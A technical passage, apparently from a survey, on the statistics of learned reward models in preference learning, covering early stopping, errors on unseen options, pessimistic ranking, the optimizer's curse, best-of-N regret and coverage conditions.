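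### Imperfect training and early stopping

All of these theorems assume that training finds the lowest log loss in the class, except the one by Sun and colleagues. They study a network that takes frozen features (embeddings) as input, and they allow the final log loss to exceed the minimum, provided the gap shrinks about as fast as the statistical error. They conclude that reward differences converge "in a large subset of the embedding space". The developer can't easily check the gap in log loss because the minimum is unknown.

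Reaching the minimum may also be undesirable for a large network. A network that can match any pattern of choices can separate the data, so the log loss has no finite minimiser. The general bound doesn't help, because a limit B keeps the rewards finite but leaves the Rademacher complexity high.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simpler model with the same problem. The features are fixed and normally distributed, there are at least as many features as observations, and the outcomes follow the model exactly. The training data are then always separated. If gradient descent runs indefinitely, the weights and the population loss grow without limit, and the error in the predicted probabilities never falls to zero.

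Stopping training early fixes this. Wu and colleagues prove that for every problem of this kind, some stopping time makes the excess loss go to zero as n grows, so the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty. For any stopping time, there is a penalty whose solution points within 45 degrees of the stopped weights, with the ratio of their lengths between 0.585 and 3.415.

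The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, so developers can't calculate it. Instead, they usually set aside some comparisons and stop training when the log loss on them is lowest. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, or networks that learn their own features. The held-out comparisons can reveal inflated rewards, but if they come from the same source as the training data, they can't reveal errors on kinds of pairs that the source never includes.

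## Relying on the fitted reward for new options

Developers usually fit a reward to score options the person has never seen, such as answer D. Errors on new options can be much larger than errors on observed ones, even when the choices determine all the weights. With n = 100 choices from {A, B, C}, the standard error is 0.22 for the gap between A and B (variance 5/n) and 0.54 for the gap between D and C (variance 29/n). The errors in the two weights tend to have the same sign, so they largely cancel in the gap between A and B but add up in the gap between D and C.

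Suppose producing D reduces the reward by 1.5 units more than producing C does, which leaves D with a true advantage of 0.29. After 100 choices, decisions between C and D based on the fitted weights would be wrong about 29% of the time. With the same margin between A and B, they would be wrong about 10% of the time. The error also grows with distance in feature space. For an answer with five times as much of both features as D, the standard error of the reward gap from C would be 2.7.

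All these errors shrink at a rate of 1/√n, but the error on a new option may not shrink at all if the observed choices cover the features poorly.

### A policy that fails at every sample size

Zhu and colleagues prove this with four actions and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The analyst knows that the weights sum to zero and that the weight vector has length at most 2. The third feature is zero for every action, so only the first two weights affect the rewards.

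| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if action 2 beats action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The person makes n − 1 comparisons between actions 1 and 2, and one between actions 2 and 3. Action 4, the best, never appears. The feature difference between actions 1 and 2 is (0, 1, 0), so the repeated comparisons measure the second weight more and more precisely. The first weight affects only the comparison between actions 2 and 3. The information about it is 0.197 however large n is, so the growing-information condition fails in the direction (1, 0, 0).

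The person picks action 2 over action 3 with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. When that happens, raising the first weight always lowers the log loss, so the fit makes it as large as the length limit allows. For large n the fitted weights approach (1.36, 0.10, −1.46), which give the last column of the table. A policy based on these weights takes action 1 and loses 1.0 compared with action 4. In the other 73% of samples the policy almost always takes action 4, so its expected loss approaches 0.27. Zhu and colleagues state a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1, but their proof uses a cruder count of the bad samples and covers only n above 500.

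In the bad samples, the first weight is off by 2.36, but this affects only one of the n comparisons. This error alone produces a design-weighted error of 2.36/√n, which goes to zero as n grows.

### Ranking by a lower confidence bound

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each option's estimated reward, which researchers call pessimism. The score of an option x is

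ŵ·(φ(x) − v) − f √( (φ(x) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ(x) − v) )

where v is the feature vector of a baseline option and f is the high-probability bound on the design-weighted error. The square root is large if the person's comparisons say little about the difference between x and the baseline.

To see why this works, write u(x) for the penalty, and suppose that each estimated reward, relative to the baseline, is within u(x) of the truth. The true reward of the chosen option is then at least its score. Its score is at least that of the best option, which is at most 2u(best) below the best option's true reward. The loss is therefore at most

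2u(best)

For a policy that takes the highest estimate without a penalty, the same steps give u(best) + u(chosen), so any badly measured option can cause a large loss if its estimate happens to be high. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the unpenalised choice needs data that cover every policy it might select, while the pessimistic choice needs data that cover only the best policy but is harder to implement.

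With action 3 as the baseline in the counterexample, action 4 differs by (0, 1, 0), the same difference the person judged n − 1 times, so its penalty shrinks like 1/√n. The penalties on actions 1 and 2 stay roughly constant and outweigh their inflated estimates. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses action 4.

However, caution can also make the policy pass over the better action. With ordinary standard errors and a one-sided 95% bound, the person must make about 1,100 comparisons before action 4 typically scores above action 3. Until then, the policy tends to take action 3 and lose 0.1. The theorem's own value of f is far more conservative and requires about 216,000 comparisons at the same confidence level, even if its unspecified constant is 1.

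The choice of baseline can also reverse the result. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In their counterexample this is action 2, which appears in every comparison. Relative to action 2, the data measure action 1 well and actions 3 and 4 badly, so the pessimistic policy takes action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.0. With a large enough penalty, this happens whatever the outcome of the single comparison.

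This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound depends on how well the data measure the best option relative to the baseline. But an analyst who does not know the best option cannot check that condition. If the first true weight were +1 instead of −1, action 1 would be best, and the baseline that worked before would lead to a loss of 1.0. No method can reliably identify the better of the two groups of actions from one comparison between them.

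When the data cover the best option, pessimism is close to the best possible method. Suppose the square root in the best option's score, without the factor f, is at most Λ. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss is then of order Λ√(d/n), and that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a similar result for comparisons of trajectories with H steps. Its bound grows like H²√(C/n), where C measures how well the data cover the best policy.

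### Picking the highest score

Selection causes a further bias. Suppose a developer scores many options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each option's estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in business decisions.

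Ben-Haim (2019) gives the proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true reward no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the best option's overestimate averages zero, the chosen option's averages at least zero.

When errors are independent and normally distributed and all options have the same true value, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Differences in true value reduce this overestimate. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, it averages 0.54 standard errors, and the developer picks the best option 73% of the time. The original article gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction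 to: The Optimizer's Curse*.

A linear reward limits how much an option can be overestimated. The errors in all the estimated rewards come from the same few weights, so an option's overestimate relative to C is at most the length of the error in ŵ times the length of the option's feature vector. Scoring a million answers doesn't raise this limit if their features stay in the same range. If each answer instead had its own independent error, the highest-scoring of a million equally good answers would be overestimated by about 4.9 standard errors on average.

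Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior. If true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.4, and an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks to 0.8. The second option then becomes the better choice. This shrinkage removes the bias if the prior and the error distribution are right, but Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get them.

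### When low average error gives low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study how error in a learned reward relates to regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error on the data distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however low, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

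For a single choice, if an option has probability q in the data and the average absolute error is ε, the error on that option can be as large as ε/q. If every option has probability at least q, the regret is at most 2ε/q, so the average error must be small compared with the probability of the rarest option to guarantee low regret. This condition is unrealistic for a language model because it can produce so many responses. If 10,000 of them are bad, at least one makes up no more than a ten-thousandth of the data, and the reward model can overrate it by 10 while adding at most 0.001 to the average error.

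Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze how this affects a developer who draws N responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Let ε now be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the model's own responses. The coverage coefficient C compares the model with a target policy, the one the developer would like to match. It is the target policy's probability of giving a response divided by the model's, averaged over responses drawn from the target policy. If the target policy always gives the same response, and the model produces that response once in 400 draws on average, C is 400.

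Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases with a regret of at least

(1/4) ε √C

With ε = 0.1 and C = 400, this is 0.5. For best-of-N, the regret bound has two terms. The first shrinks like C/N because more draws make a good response more likely to appear, and the second grows like ε√N because more draws also turn up rare responses whose learned reward is too high.

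Suppose the learned reward is perfect except for one bad response, which it overrates by 10 and which the model produces on average once in 10,000 draws. The root-mean-square error is only 0.1. The chance that the bad response turns up at least once is 1% in 100 draws and 63% in 10,000. If it turns up and has the highest learned reward, the developer returns it.

Even with the best N, the regret of best-of-N can be of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε. When ε is 0.001, this means a regret of about 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-N is nearly optimal only under stronger coverage, where no response is much more probable under the ideal policy than under the language model.

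### Pessimism for language models

Huang and colleagues also propose a pessimistic alternative. It drops responses whose learned reward is below a threshold and returns one of the rest with probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds the threshold. A parameter β limits how much more probable any response can become. With the right β, the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and drawing more responses does not weaken the guarantee. However, the right β depends on C and ε, which the developer doesn't know. The method also needs on the order of 1/ε draws, compared with ε^(−2/3) for best-of-N. When ε is 0.001, that is about 1,000 draws instead of 100.

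*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise finds that favoring the highest-scoring response less strongly can help when the reward model is poor. The paper's regret bound for best-of-N grows with the reward model's largest error on any response, which can be large even when the average error over the data is small.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative because it penalises all unusual responses alike. They instead estimate uncertainty separately for each response by training a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal state. They then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the learned reward. The table shows the accuracy of a small Llama model on three reasoning benchmarks at the best N and at N = 512.

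| Benchmark | Learned reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, where Yu and colleagues had trained the small network, and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. But the last column shows the results of picking the most typical response without using the learned reward. This beat the learned reward on all three benchmarks and the combination on two. The gains from the penalty are therefore weak evidence that it corrects a useful reward, since much of the benefit may come from avoiding odd responses.

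Developers more often penalise the whole policy for departing from a reference model, by maximising the average learned reward minus 1/η times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from that model. The resulting policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(η × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(η), so a rare response stays fairly rare even if the learned reward greatly overrates it.

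Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with this objective, a developer can use the fitted reward without adding a penalty for uncertainty. If the data cover the best policy, on the order of 1/ε comparisons are enough to come within ε of the best value of the objective. That value includes the divergence penalty, so the guarantee is not about reward alone. Their bound for data collected during training also contains the factor exp(η), which is about 2.7 when η = 1 and about 22,000 when η = 10.

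A divergence penalty cannot replace coverage. In the four-action counterexample, suppose the reference policy takes each action equally often and η = 1. If action 2 has won its single comparison, the penalized policy still takes action 1 or 2 about 80% of the time. Fluri and colleagues prove that, under penalties of this kind, a learned reward with low error can still lead to high regret.

The other recent guarantees also depend on coverage. The 1/n bound in *Beyond RLHF* is multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which acts much like the inverse of Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, poor coverage hurts every method limited to comparisons of the starting model's responses. New comparisons help only if the model sometimes produces good responses. The paper cites a 2025 result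 by Foster and colleagues that even a learner that can collect new data as it goes needs a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage coefficient.

### When consistent weights are enough

Consistent weights lead to good decisions if the developer chooses from a fixed, finite list of options, the observed choices cover every direction of feature space, and the model is correct for both old and new options. The error in the estimated reward gap between two options is at most the length of ŵ − w* times the distance between their feature vectors. As n grows, this bound falls below half the smallest nonzero gap in true reward, and from then on the fitted reward correctly orders every pair of options whose true rewards differ.

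In the running example, D has never been an option, but it is the best of the four answers, with a reward ln 2 higher than that of the runner-up, A. The other answers' feature vectors are all within √2 of D's, so any fitted weights within 0.49 of the true ones rank D first. The weights fitted to the 60 choices are 0.32 away and rank D first. The developer needs no pessimism here, because the chance that D fails to come first is about 1% after 100 choices from {A, B, C} and about one in a million after 400.

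If the features are bounded, the regret goes to zero even when the list is infinite, because the error shrinks for all options at once. The developer may, however, keep picking an option that is very slightly worse than the best. Without a bound, a tiny error in the weights can greatly reduce the true reward. Suppose length has a true weight of −0.01 and a fitted weight of +0.01. This hardly matters among answers of ordinary length, but a search for the highest score will keep making answers longer, because each extra unit of length raises the fitted reward while lowering the true one.
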